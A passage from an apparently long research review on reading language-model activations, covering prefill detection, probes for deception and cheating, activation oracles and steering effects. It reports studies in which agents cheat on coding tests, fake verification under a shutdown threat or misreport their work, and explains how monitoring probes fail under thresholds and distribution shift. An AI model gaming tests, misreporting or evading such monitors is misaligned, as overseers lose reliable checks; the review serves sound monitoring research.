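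If the caption's interpretation is right, three or four of the instruct model's own words, placed in the wrong context, leave it less certain for hundreds of tokens. This evidence also comes from live generation. The base model shows the opposite pattern, so it is unlikely that open prompts simply lead to more varied text in every model.

### Changing the model's report of a prefill

Llama 3.1 70B can also sometimes report that someone has prefilled its reply. Asvin G. and Lindsey told it in the system prompt that there was a 50% chance of this, and asked it to answer the question, analyse its answer and finish with a verdict. In one published transcript, the model correctly reported a prefill, explaining that the opening was more poetic than its usual tone.

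To find out what the verdict depends on, the researchers intervened on the key-value cache. They overwrote the stored keys and values for the user's prompt with those from the other prompt in the pair, which had the same number of tokens. The reply itself stayed as it was. They made the change in two directions:

- The model freely chose a food and correctly reported no prefill. With the cache from the haggis prompt in place, it reported a prefill that had never happened. This worked in all eight domains for at least one choice of when to start the patch, and in five of the eight when the patch began at the first token.
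- The model received "Haggis is" after the open prompt and correctly reported a prefill. With the cache from the haggis prompt in place, it stopped doing so. The researchers tried this in the five domains where short prefills reliably triggered a report. The probability of the "prefilled" verdict began between 0.56 and 0.99, and fell below 0.01 in every domain except chemical elements, where it fell to 0.16.

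The patch still worked when it began after the answer, at the start of the model's analysis. The activations for the answer were already cached by then, and the patch didn't change them. The model therefore seems to make the comparison when it produces a verdict, by attending back to the user's prompt. The poetic opening also can't be the whole basis for such verdicts, because the patch reverses them without changing a word of the reply.

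Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that the positions of the user's prompt store the model's intended topic, and that the model compares this intention with what it reads in the reply. But the patch also replaces the question. A model that attends to "Describe haggis" and finds a reply about pizza could report a problem because the reply doesn't answer the question, whether or not it ever planned to write about haggis. This simpler explanation fits the unpatched runs less well, since the model flagged haggis even though it was a good answer to the open prompt, but an odd opening could explain that too. The patching results show that the verdict depends on the cached prompt, but they are weaker evidence that the prompt positions store a plan.

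The researchers also tested whether the verdict uses the same internal signal as the entropy effect. At each layer, they computed the difference between attention's output with the original cache and its output with the patched one. They split this difference into a part within the directions for entropy and surprise and a part outside them. Adding only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the second reproduced the full effect of the patch. The model therefore answers a question about prefills using a different signal from the one that lowers its entropy on its own text.

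### Recognition or familiarity

This separation helps with an older disagreement about whether models recognise their own writing. When a language model judges which of two replies is better, it often prefers its own. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, traced this to perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise per token. Most of the models they tested favoured text with low perplexity more strongly than human judges did. When the difference in perplexity between two replies was held equal, four of six models chose a reply about equally often whether or not they had written it. On this account, a model prefers its own text because it is familiar, and would prefer other text just as much if it were equally familiar.

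More recent evidence suggests that familiarity isn't the only factor. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares judges' own outputs with others in the same quarter of the perplexity range, using a ratio that exceeds 1 when judges favour themselves. In the lowest quarter, the ratio was 1.48 on a coding benchmark but 1.03, almost no preference, on a health benchmark. The ratio was higher for outputs that a judge identified as its own. But each quarter is wide enough that a judge's own outputs could still have lower perplexity than the others within it.

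In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) showed the model one text at a time and asked whether it had written each one. It told its own texts from human ones with 57% to 66% accuracy on three of four datasets, and did no better than chance on the fourth. The base model was at chance on all four. The Instruct model's own texts had much lower perplexity, so perplexity would have been a good clue, but the model's answers barely correlated with it (0.16 at most).

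Ackerman and Panickssery also found a vector for these judgements by subtracting the activations for human texts from those for the model's own. Adding it at layers 14 to 16 made the model say it had written almost any text, and subtracting it made the model say it hadn't. The vector worked even when they added it only while the model read the text, and not at the answer position. After the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model could hardly tell its own writing from that of other chat models, so it may mostly be detecting how chatbots write in general.

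Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that both sides are partly right: the entropy effect, like the preference for familiar text, depends largely on surprise, while explicit judgments about who wrote a text use another mechanism. Familiarity probably explains much of the entropy gap, but this does not remove the problem with off-policy recordings. If unfamiliar words change a model's activations and make its next predictions less certain, recordings on those words describe the model in that condition, even if it does not represent who wrote them.

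### Newer models and altered histories

Asvin G. and Lindsey did much of this work on Llama 3.1 70B alone, and all the models they tested are well behind the current frontier. Their prompts are short and simple. They didn't test agents, whose contexts mix the model's own words with large amounts of other text, such as files and tool output. Nobody has yet repeated the internal measurements with agents, but several groups have tested whether more recent models detect text that is presented as their own but was written by someone else.

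Open models are mostly poor at recognising when text in their context is not their own. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave four open reasoning models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, written reasoning that had a 50% chance of containing a change. Even with a warning in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than chance in most conditions, including when another model had written all of the reasoning. Without a warning, they were at chance. They detected changes to other models' reasoning about as well as changes to their own, which suggests that they were responding to oddities in general. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim found that ten open models claimed an average of 25.3% of prefilled replies as intended. Recognition appeared only in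 models with at least 8 billion parameters, and it depended on the wording of the question and on safety-related cues.

Some commercial models are better at recognising inserted text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, used harmless choices, such as indie games or blockbusters, rather than safety-related content, because a model might reject a harmful prefill simply for being harmful. They kept only the choices on which a model gave the same answer to seven wordings of the question, and inserted text that argued for the opposite choice. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on their position, and never flagged a reply that was its own. With the strongest prompting, it identified 95% of insertions into its reasoning, which for closed models was imitated in the visible reply.

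A model can also respond to a prefill without reporting it. Wang and colleagues measured how often each model returned to its usual choice, which they call resistance. Across models and conditions, resistance barely correlated with detection (0.08). With a made-up earlier turn, Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual choice without flagging the insertion in 28% of cases. When another model rephrased the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models detected it much more often, but their resistance hardly changed. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text argued against the model's usual choice. A researcher therefore can't establish that a prefill is harmless by asking the model whether it noticed it.

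The results for agents are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of transcripts in which its supposed earlier turns contained seriously misaligned actions, but the researchers had no genuine transcripts of that kind, so they could not measure how often it would wrongly disown its own. On ordinary software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly every transcript, including most of its own successful ones. GPT-5.2 was more likely to claim a transcript if the task had succeeded. In one set of transcripts, the evaluation software had added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that the messages were not its own, and its verdicts changed substantially when the researchers removed the tags.

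Wang and colleagues replaced single assistant turns in 2,772 items built from existing conversations and asked 14 models to judge whether a turn was original. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers instead asked the models only to continue the conversation, just Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 remarked on replaced turns, and they did so very rarely.

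## Probes and other readers trained on recorded activations

A model's activations can differ between its own text and someone else's, whether or not it detects the change of author. This matters to anyone who trains a tool on recorded activations and then uses it to monitor a model as it generates text. The tool may be a probe, a steering vector or a second language model that describes activations in words.

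The training recordings usually come from off-policy text. Labelled examples of dangerous behaviour are scarce, so developers usually ask another language model to write some, as Checkervarty (2026) explains in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*.

### Clues that don't carry over

A probe picks up whatever separates the two classes in its training text. If all the refusals in a dataset answer questions about weapons, and all the other replies answer questions about cooking, a probe for refusal can get a perfect score by detecting weapons. It will then flag a helpful answer about the history of swords as a refusal. Differences in style can mislead a probe in the same way if one model wrote the honest replies and another wrote the dishonest ones. Checkervarty guards against the topic problem in three of the four test sets for harmful replies by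 including each prompt twice, once with a harmful reply and once with a harmless one, so a probe that detects only the topic scores at chance.

Researchers usually score a probe by its AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. A probe can have a high AUC without detecting the behaviour itself. Suppose an agent cheats in 10 of 100 runs on an easy task and in 60 of 100 runs on an impossible one. A probe that detects only the task gives every run on the impossible task the same high score and every run on the easy task the same low score. There are 70 × 130 = 9,100 pairs of a cheating run and an honest one. The probe ranks 5,400 of them correctly and 400 wrongly, and the other 3,300 are ties, which count as half. Its AUC is 0.77, although it can't distinguish cheating runs from honest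 ones within either task.

### A forum experiment on cheating

Something like this probably happened in *Emotion steering moves cheat*, a post one researcher submitted to the forum LessWrong in 2026. The forum's software rejected it under a rule against text written or edited by a language model. The experiments used only one small model, Gemma-2-2B, so the results need replication.

The model plays a coding assistant that has failed a benchmark seven times and faces shutdown if it fails again. It can cheat, for example by setting a variable that falsely marks its solution as verified. The main experiment combined three such scenarios with different kinds of steering to make 17 conditions, with 50 runs in each. Probes read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They scored between 0.80 and 0.90 on new runs from the conditions they were trained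 on, but only 0.49 to 0.52 on a condition the author had left out of training.

The post calls the higher figure a within-condition score, but the author must have pooled runs from different conditions to get it. All the runs in a condition appear to share one prompt and one steering setting, so their activations at the last prompt token are the same and can't show which runs will cheat. The probe therefore had 17 distinct vectors to learn from, not 850. Since cheating rates ranged from 0% to 56%, the probe could score well just by recognising the condition. The author concludes from the lower figure that the model doesn't settle on cheating before it starts to write. That figure shows, at most, that the probe couldn't predict which new conditions would lead to more cheating.

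The author then tried to reduce cheating with directions from other probes, which were trained on activations during the replies. Subtracting the cheating probe's direction from every token at layer 20 hardly changed the cheating rate. Averaged across three conditions, the rate did not change when one Claude model judged the replies and fell by 9 percentage points when another did. Almost all of that fall came from one condition.

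A probe of this kind may be detecting something the model has already done. Once the cheating line is in the code, later activations reflect it, and removing a direction from those activations doesn't remove the line. A property can also be easy to read but have little effect on what follows, as with output entropy in Asvin G. and Lindsey's steering test.

Steering with emotion vectors changed how often the model cheated. In one scenario, it cheated in 26% of runs without steering, 44% when steered towards "calm and confident", and 4% when steered the opposite way. But in another scenario, where it cheated in 46% of runs without steering, all six steering settings reduced cheating, regardless of direction.

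The author explains this by saying that adding a direction works but suppressing one doesn't. The experiments can't establish this, because the two interventions also used different layers and directions. Subtracting a direction derived from stories about authorised and unauthorised agents also reduced cheating from 65% to 20% in one scenario. The choice of direction is a more likely explanation, and it fits the tool-use experiment on Llama 3.1 70B, where a probe's direction worked much worse than the difference of means.

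Even the null result is uncertain, because the measurements were unreliable. In one scenario, one judge found cheating in 80% of the untouched runs, while the other found it in 33% of the same runs.

### Thresholds and rare behaviour

A probe can also rank live examples correctly and still fail as a monitor. To raise an alarm, it needs a threshold, which developers set on recordings. If r is the share of replies that are dishonest, t the share of those that the probe catches, and f the share of honest replies that it flags by mistake, then

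share of alarms that are correct = r·t / (r·t + (1 − r)·f)

Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 replies, of which 100 are dishonest. On the recordings, the probe's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for honest replies and on 3 for dishonest ones. Its AUC is 0.98. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of honest replies. If the chatbot's own style moves every live score by the same amount, the AUC stays at 0.98, but the alarms change a great deal:

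| Live scores compared with recordings | Dishonest replies caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 75 | 99 | 43% |
| Higher by 1 | 95 | about 910 | 9% |
| Lower by 1 | 37 | 4 | 90% |

Even with no shift, more than half of the alarms are false, because dishonest replies are so rare.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, found a similar problem when studying agents that misreport their work to users. They replayed the agents' transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. On transcripts from Gemini models, the probe for false claims had an AUC of 0.979, but with a threshold that flagged 1% of innocent turns, it caught only 19% of the 37 transcripts containing such claims. It caught 57% when the threshold flagged 2% of innocent turns, and all 37 transcripts at 5%.

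The benchmark's transcripts average 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, the 5% threshold would flag 56% of honest transcripts of that length (1 − 0.95¹⁶). GLM-4.7-Flash didn't write the transcripts, so its activations can help detect a false report but don't record what happened inside Gemini.

### Probes that transfer

Some properties are much easier to carry over to new text than others. Checkervarty trained probes on Gemma-3-27B for three properties: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. When trained on the test distributions themselves, all three kinds of probe reached an AUC of about 0.98, so the activations contain the information. The difference appeared when the probes learned from one kind of conversation and had to classify others:

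| Property | AUC on other kinds of synthetic conversation | AUC on other kinds of real conversation |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Instruction followed | 0.80 | 0.59 |

About ten synthetic examples of any single kind of conversation were enough for half of the possible improvement. More examples of the same kind therefore help less than examples of a kind the probe wasn't trained on, at least for following instructions. A model can fail to follow instructions in many ways, such as refusing without reason or contradicting a source, and these failures may have little in common internally. Checkervarty also cites a study by Kirch and colleagues, who found that the method of generating training data matters most for behaviours defined by intent, which is a concern for probes meant to detect deception. But Checkervarty's test conversations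 are fixed texts too, so the results measure transfer between datasets, and a model's live replies might differ further.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) includes tests closer to live use. Some score models on their own replies in scenarios that encourage lying, such as insider trading. In Llama 3.3 70B, a single probe trained on all the paper's domains of truthfulness did about as well as the best probes trained on individual domains. The paper also found that the cosine between the training and test directions predicts how well a probe will transfer, provided the calculation accounts for the covariance of the activations.

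### Reading a trained model through its base model

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) deliberately used one model's activations to grade another model's text. They wanted to train Gemma-3-12B to correct its own factual errors. Checking each correction with a larger model and a web search is expensive, so they trained probes to imitate those checks. When a monitoring probe flags a claim, the model being trained must keep, retract or correct it. The response is then run through a frozen copy of the original model, and reward probes grade it from the copy's activations.

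If the probes read the activations of the model under training, the model could learn to change those activations without improving its answers. Because they read a frozen copy instead, the model can affect its grade only by writing different text. It could still learn to write text that the probes grade wrongly, but checks by Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest that it mostly improved. The complete system, which chose the best of 32 candidate corrections, reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 of those points came from the model making fewer errors on its own. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the reply as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the reply more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes, so the evaluation isn't fully independent.

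After training, Prasad and colleagues tested whether the reward probes worked without the frozen copy. They used the probes to choose among candidate corrections, once with the original model's activations and once with the trained model's, and the success rates were essentially the same. This is good evidence that the probes' rankings held after the weights changed, though it comes from one training run that barely changed the model's scores on standard benchmarks.

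The monitoring probe had an AUC of 0.94 on recordings, but with a fixed threshold it caught only 56% to 61% of hallucinations while the trained model was writing. Between 85% and 88% of its alarms were correct. AUC measures something different from these percentages, so the figures don't show how much worse the probe did in live use. The conditions had also changed, since the probe now read the trained model's activations and another probe, instead of Gemini, had to find the claims.

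### Using the difference between recordings

The mismatch between a dataset and a model's own writing can itself be useful to measure. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method based on *persona vectors*. A persona vector is the difference of means between replies that show a trait, such as flattery, and replies that suppress it. Before fine-tuning a model on a dataset, researchers can calculate how far each example would push the model along this vector v. In the notation used earlier for the activation h of a reply y to a prompt x, this *projection difference* is

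v · h(x, y_data) − v · h(x, y_model)

where y_data is the reply in the dataset and y_model is the model's own. Both follow the same prompt, so a flattering reply doesn't stand out if the model would have flattered the user anyway. According to the book, the method finds harmful training examples that filters based on language models miss.

The book also reports that the projection at the last prompt token predicts how strongly the model will show the trait in its reply. As in the cheating experiment, that activation is the same for every rollout from a given prompt, so it can predict how the model tends to respond to the prompt but not how rollouts will differ from one another.

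Another method compares two models on the same text, and works even when the text is random. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned to have narrow peculiarities, such as false beliefs about baking or a habit of giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of web text, subtracted the original's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens. Adding the result to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generated text made its replies resemble the training data. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model trained on financial advice produced a pitch for high-growth stocks.

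An AI agent with these results and five chances to question the models identified the general subject of the training for 91% of them. An agent without the results had 50 chances and identified it for 39%.

The method works because narrow training changes activations in a similar way on every text. For a given text s, the difference between the two models is

h_tuned(s) − h_original(s) = b + e(s)

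where b is the same for every text and e(s) varies. Averaging over many unrelated texts cancels most of e(s) and leaves b. If all the training documents are about baking, the model can predict them better by representing baking before it has read anything, so b points towards baking. The effect doesn't depend on who wrote the text.

Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the component along b with its value in the original model. The fine-tuned models became worse at predicting their training documents. Two of the three models tested became better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if b is a form of overfitting. The third became slightly worse, but it was sensitive to any replacement of this kind. Adding unrelated documents to the training data weakened the trace, and ordinary chat training left little or none. The method's success with random text therefore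 does not show that it would work on models with broader training.

### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. For example, a researcher can give it the activations from the end of a question about a neighbour's lock and ask why the chatbot is about to refuse. If it answers that the request may involve burglary, it may have read the chatbot's reasons from the activations, or it may only have recovered the words "neighbour" and "lock" and guessed from those, as an ordinary model could from the transcript. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls the second possibility *text inversion*.

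The paper tested the oracles on three tasks in which recovering nearby text doesn't help, and they scored at or only slightly above chance on all three. They couldn't predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written it, or identify the information missing from a logic puzzle. They also couldn't reliably recognise reasoning that justified an answer chosen to please the user but didn't mention the user. They did better at detecting subtle steering before it affected the text, which suggests they can extract at least some information that isn't in the words.

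The failure with flattering answers may partly be a threshold problem. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that the oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On a task of this kind, an oracle's answers were right only 50% of the time, but its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" had an AUC of 0.83.

The paper also tested whether oracles improve when they train on the target model's own writing. The original training used web pages and asked the oracle to predict the tokens before or after a given activation. Replacing the web pages with the model's own reasoning raised the score on a new benchmark only from 0.244 to 0.274, where 0 is chance. A better set of questions and answers raised it to 0.310. These questions also came from the model's own reasoning, so on-policy text may account for some of that gain too. The new questions had to be hard to answer from the preceding text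 alone, which directly discourages text inversion. Better questions seem to have mattered more here than the change in the source of the text.

### A test against counterfactual experiments

If off-policy text were the only problem, tools that read a model's activations on its own replies should help explain those replies. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme. They judged an explanation by whether it helps predict what the model would do if the prompt were different.

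An AI investigator looked for surprising behaviour in 30 replies to each prompt, then edited the prompt and sampled again. In one case, Gemma-3-27B wrongly described the output of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 replies, so the original names had apparently caused it.

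The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had changed it by at most 15. In some versions, Claude could also use one of three tools to read the target model's activations:

- an activation oracle;
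- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words;
- a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into labelled features.

None of the tools helped overall. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, they changed the AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004 compared with the transcript alone, depending on the settings, and none of these changes was statistically significant. The result was similar with a second target model and with predictors from OpenAI and Google. An automated search for better prompts and settings for the tools also failed.

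The tools did help in some cases. For randomNum, the natural-language autoencoder's output described the model as probably generating a number between min and max, which helped Claude predict that the parameter names caused the error. In other cases the tools' output lacked the relevant information or misled Claude, and this cancelled out the gains. The output usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which were mostly visible in the transcript already, but almost never described one as the cause of the other. Among the edits that changed a behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output made the causal link explicit for only 0.6%. Earlier studies had found the same kinds of tool useful on models with narrow fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such training leaves concepts in the activations that appear nowhere in the prompt, so a tool can find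 them by detecting whatever is out of place. The causes of ordinary behaviour are usually in the prompt already, and it is hard to tell which part matters.

The tools in this test could only read activations, because an intervention would have come close to running the experiment that Claude was trying to predict. Some outcomes may be impossible to predict without running the experiment. The behaviours were also simpler than those Anthropic uses these tools to study in its safety reports, which often make claims about what a model believed. In a post on Anthropic's research blog, Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a report that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. They point out that this is reassuring only if the model would have acted differently had it thought otherwise, which is a causal claim. They recommend treating such claims based on these tools as suggestive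 evidence and, where possible, testing them by intervening on the prompt or the activations.

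## How an intervention acts through the text the model goes on to write

Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing causal claims by intervening, but what such a test measures depends on whether the model is writing during it. If a researcher adds a refusal vector while the model replays a saved reply, some token probabilities change but the reply stays the same. If the researcher adds the vector while the model is writing, it can change a word, and that word can change every later activation.

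### The total effect and what fixed text can measure

Let π₀ be the chatbot's ordinary policy and π₁ its policy with the intervention switched on. For a given prompt x, let Y₀ be the reply it would write without the intervention and Y₁ the reply it would write with it. Statisticians call these *potential outcomes*, because only one of them happens in any given run. Let R(y) be 1 if the reply y is a refusal and 0 otherwise. The *total effect* is

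TE = E[R(Y₁)] − E[R(Y₀)]

On a fixed text s, the corresponding difference is R(s) − R(s), which is zero whatever the intervention does. A researcher can only measure how much the intervention changes the probability of that text:

Δ(s) = Σₜ [ log π₁(sₜ | x, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) − log π₀(sₜ | x, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ]

*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) uses a measure of this kind. It compares a high and a low value of an internal feature, and averages the difference in log-probability over the tokens of a fixed answer. Averaging makes long and short answers comparable, but it can make a large effect look small. For example, a mean increase of 0.01 per token makes a 500-token answer about 150 times as likely.

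### Separating the direct effect from the effect of changed text

To see how much of the total effect comes through the text, cut the reply at some point, for example between the chatbot's reasoning and its final answer. Let Q(a, m) be the probability of a refusal when the text before the cut is m and the intervention is on (a = 1) or off (a = 0). If the chatbot writes M₀ before the cut without the intervention and M₁ with it, then

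TE = E[Q(1, M₁)] − E[Q(0, M₀)]

= { E[Q(1, M₀)] − E[Q(0, M₀)] } + { E[Q(1, M₁)] − E[Q(1, M₀)] }

The left-hand bracket is the *direct effect* of the intervention, measured with the text held fixed. The right-hand bracket is the *text-carried effect*, which is the difference made by changing the text while the intervention stays on.

The term E[Q(1, M₀)] describes a steered answer after unsteered reasoning, which doesn't happen in an ordinary run. Medical researchers face the same problem when they ask how much of a drug's effect comes through, for example, lower blood pressure. They can't give a patient the drug and keep the patient's blood pressure where it would have been without the drug, so they need strong assumptions. With a language model, a researcher can paste in the unsteered reasoning and switch the steering on for the answer.

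The split between direct and text-carried effects depends on where the text is cut. If the cut comes just before the last word, nearly all of the effect counts as text-carried. A researcher can also compare the intervention on and off using M₁ as the text instead of M₀. This gives a different direct effect if the intervention works better on some texts than on others.

Even when the text is fixed, steering can affect later tokens through the key-value cache. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) measures the size of this effect in Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model. Vitenko steered the model away from checking its work by adding a vector at the paragraph breaks in its reasoning. On 1,319 school mathematics questions, live steering cut the number of tokens by 45.8% and accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. Vitenko then replayed each of 789 steered answers to harder questions, 1.93 million tokens in all, with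 and without steering.

About 1% of the tokens came straight after a steered break, and steering changed their probability by a median factor of 793. Steering could affect the other tokens only through the cache. For those tokens, the median factor was 1.00, and 99.1% of the factors were between 0.8 and 1.2. Little of the effect therefore came through the cache, although the remaining 0.9% amounts to about 20 tokens per answer.

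This suggests that the steering mostly changes how a paragraph begins, and that the model then continues from the new beginning. Another of Vitenko's experiments supports this. On 400 competition-style mathematics questions, steering saved 32.2% of tokens. Banning eight words, including "Wait" and "But", at the start of a paragraph saved 24.8% without changing the activations. Changing the text alone can therefore produce about three-quarters of the saving. The work is a preprint by one author on one family of models, so others still need to replicate it.

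### Effects that outlast the steering

If the text carries most of an effect, the effect should continue after the steering stops. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered four models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters at only the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next four. This often kept much of the effect of steering throughout the reply, with less damage to the models' general abilities. In one example, steering the last prompt token made a model begin its reply with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further steering.

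Brief steering also affected whether a model put its final answer in a box, long after the steering had ended. This effect is hard to explain by the first word of the reply. Zhu and Zhu suggest that it could persist through either a lasting change in the model's internal state or the generated text, but their experiments don't distinguish between the two.

*Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) comes closer to separating them. Liu steered single neurons that make a model switch from English to Chinese, or multiply instead of add. After the steering stopped, the switch to Chinese persisted at rates of 0.83 to 1.0, but the switch to multiplication at only 0.08 to 0.33. On 11 of 12 prompts, the opening text alone was enough to keep the model writing in Chinese. A few words of Chinese make more Chinese very likely, whereas one multiplication is a weaker predictor of how the model will do the next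 sum.

When an intervention replaces a token, the new token stays in the context, so the finished reply can change a lot even if the model's activations barely change at the next step. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It reports little change in the model's internal state one step after an intervention that replaced one token, and it recommends repeating the intervention throughout generation. That is good advice for an effect that depends on the activations alone.

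### Amplification

A hypothetical coding agent can cheat by writing code that passes only the tests it has been given. In each sentence of its reasoning, it has a 2% chance of committing to this plan, and steering raises the chance to 5%. Once it commits to the plan, it never abandons it. The probability that it has committed after n sentences is 1 − 0.98ⁿ without steering and 1 − 0.95ⁿ with it.

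| Sentences | Committed without steering | Committed with steering | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 3 |
| 20 | 33% | 64% | 31 |
| 30 | 45% | 79% | 33 |
| 100 | 87% | 99% | 13 |

Steering has an effect of 3 points when a researcher replays uncommitted reasoning and looks at the next sentence, but 31 points when the agent generates 20 sentences live. The effect shrinks in very long runs because the agent nearly always commits eventually, with or without steering.

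The effect of steering can also be split here into a direct part and a part carried by the text. Without steering, the agent has a 68% chance of not having committed before the twentieth and last sentence, so turning steering on for only that sentence adds 0.68 × 3 points, or about 2 points. The other 29 points come from the steered agent having written different text in the first 19 sentences.

### Cancellation

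Live generation can also make an effect smaller. Say that steering raises the chance of a changed first sentence from 10% to 50%, but that the model returns to its original course in 90% of those cases. The outcome changes only when it doesn't return, so the rate goes from 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% to 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%. An effect of 40 points on the first sentence has become an effect of 4 points on the outcome. (Models can return in this way after other kinds of change too: a sentence deleted from a model's reasoning sometimes reappears later in different words.)

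This calculation assumes that steering doesn't affect the chance of returning. If steering lowered that chance from 90% to 80%, the steered rate would be 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%, and the effect would more than double, to 9 points. A test of only the first sentence would miss this. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) found an effect of this kind. Steering that suppressed backtracking after a model proposed a wrong answer made the model less likely to reach the right one, and steering in the opposite direction made it slightly more likely.

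A large change in the text can also have little effect on the outcome if the changed text wasn't affecting the outcome anyway. Vitenko examined 1,000 traces of the unsteered model and found that it already had the right answer before 42.6% of the paragraphs in which it expressed doubt. In 97% of those cases, its checking left the answer unchanged. Removing such checks reduces the number of tokens without lowering accuracy. On competition problems, where checking was more useful, steering lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 points.

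### Compounding errors and the dispute over exposure bias

Researchers who train models to imitate people met the same problem earlier. In imitation learning, a learner watches an expert, for instance a person driving a car, and learns to predict the expert's actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, discuss what happens when the learner drives by itself. Let ε be its error rate in situations the expert gets into, T the number of steps, and J the total cost of mistakes, with a maximum of 1 per step. They credit earlier work by Ross and Bagnell with the bound

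J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

One factor of T is the number of chances to make a mistake. The other arises because a mistake can take the learner into unfamiliar situations and spoil every remaining step.

The worst case really is quadratic for small ε. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹) / 4ε

If each output should follow from the one before, a single error makes every later output wrong until a second error happens to correct it. With an error probability of ε = 0.01 per step and T = 100 steps, the learner makes one mistake on average when it always receives the correct previous output, and about 29 when it has to use its own.

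But the cost grows only in proportion to T if mistakes are easy to repair. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is. Here ε is the learner's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to, so it can't be measured on data from the expert's driving. Their training method, DAgger, therefore lets the learner drive and asks the expert what the learner should have done.

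The same kind of reasoning gives an upper limit on the effect of an intervention. Let dₜ be the distance between the steered and unsteered probabilities for the token at position t, defined as half the sum of the absolute differences. If both versions of the model use the same random numbers in the best possible way, they choose different tokens at that position with probability dₜ. If they never choose differently, they write the same reply. So

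|TE| ≤ Σₜ E[dₜ]

where the average is over the unsteered model's own rollouts. A researcher can calculate this by replaying cached rollouts. With an average distance of 0.001, the total effect can't exceed 5 points in a reply of 50 tokens. In a reply of 1,000 tokens the limit is 100 points, which says nothing. For text from another author, even the short-reply calculation is invalid, because the average would cover the wrong situations.

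The mismatch between training on fixed text and generating from a model's own output is called *exposure bias*. Researchers disagree about how serious it is. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) finds that the mismatch reduces quality only to a limited extent, and that the loss doesn't grow as the preceding text gets longer. It attributes this to the models' ability to recover from poor text. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) applies the bound from imitation learning to language models and concludes that errors do accumulate. It also argues that perplexity can't detect the accumulation because researchers measure it on fixed text, and reports that models with less exposure bias write better text.

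Schmidt (2019), by contrast, argues in *Generalization in Generation* that training on fixed text follows directly from the goal of making that text as likely as possible, and that a model with enough capacity could learn to match the distribution of its training text this way. On this account, the problem is that the model fails to generalise to contexts outside its training data, and the remedy is better generalisation.

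These positions are partly compatible, since the bound describes the worst case for error growth and the recovery experiments measured what happened in particular models. All three papers predate the current generation of models, so they don't establish how quickly errors grow today. Interpretability researchers also have a narrower question, because someone who adds a steering vector needs to know whether the model recovers from that particular change, perhaps while the vector is still being applied.

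### Recovery while the steering continues

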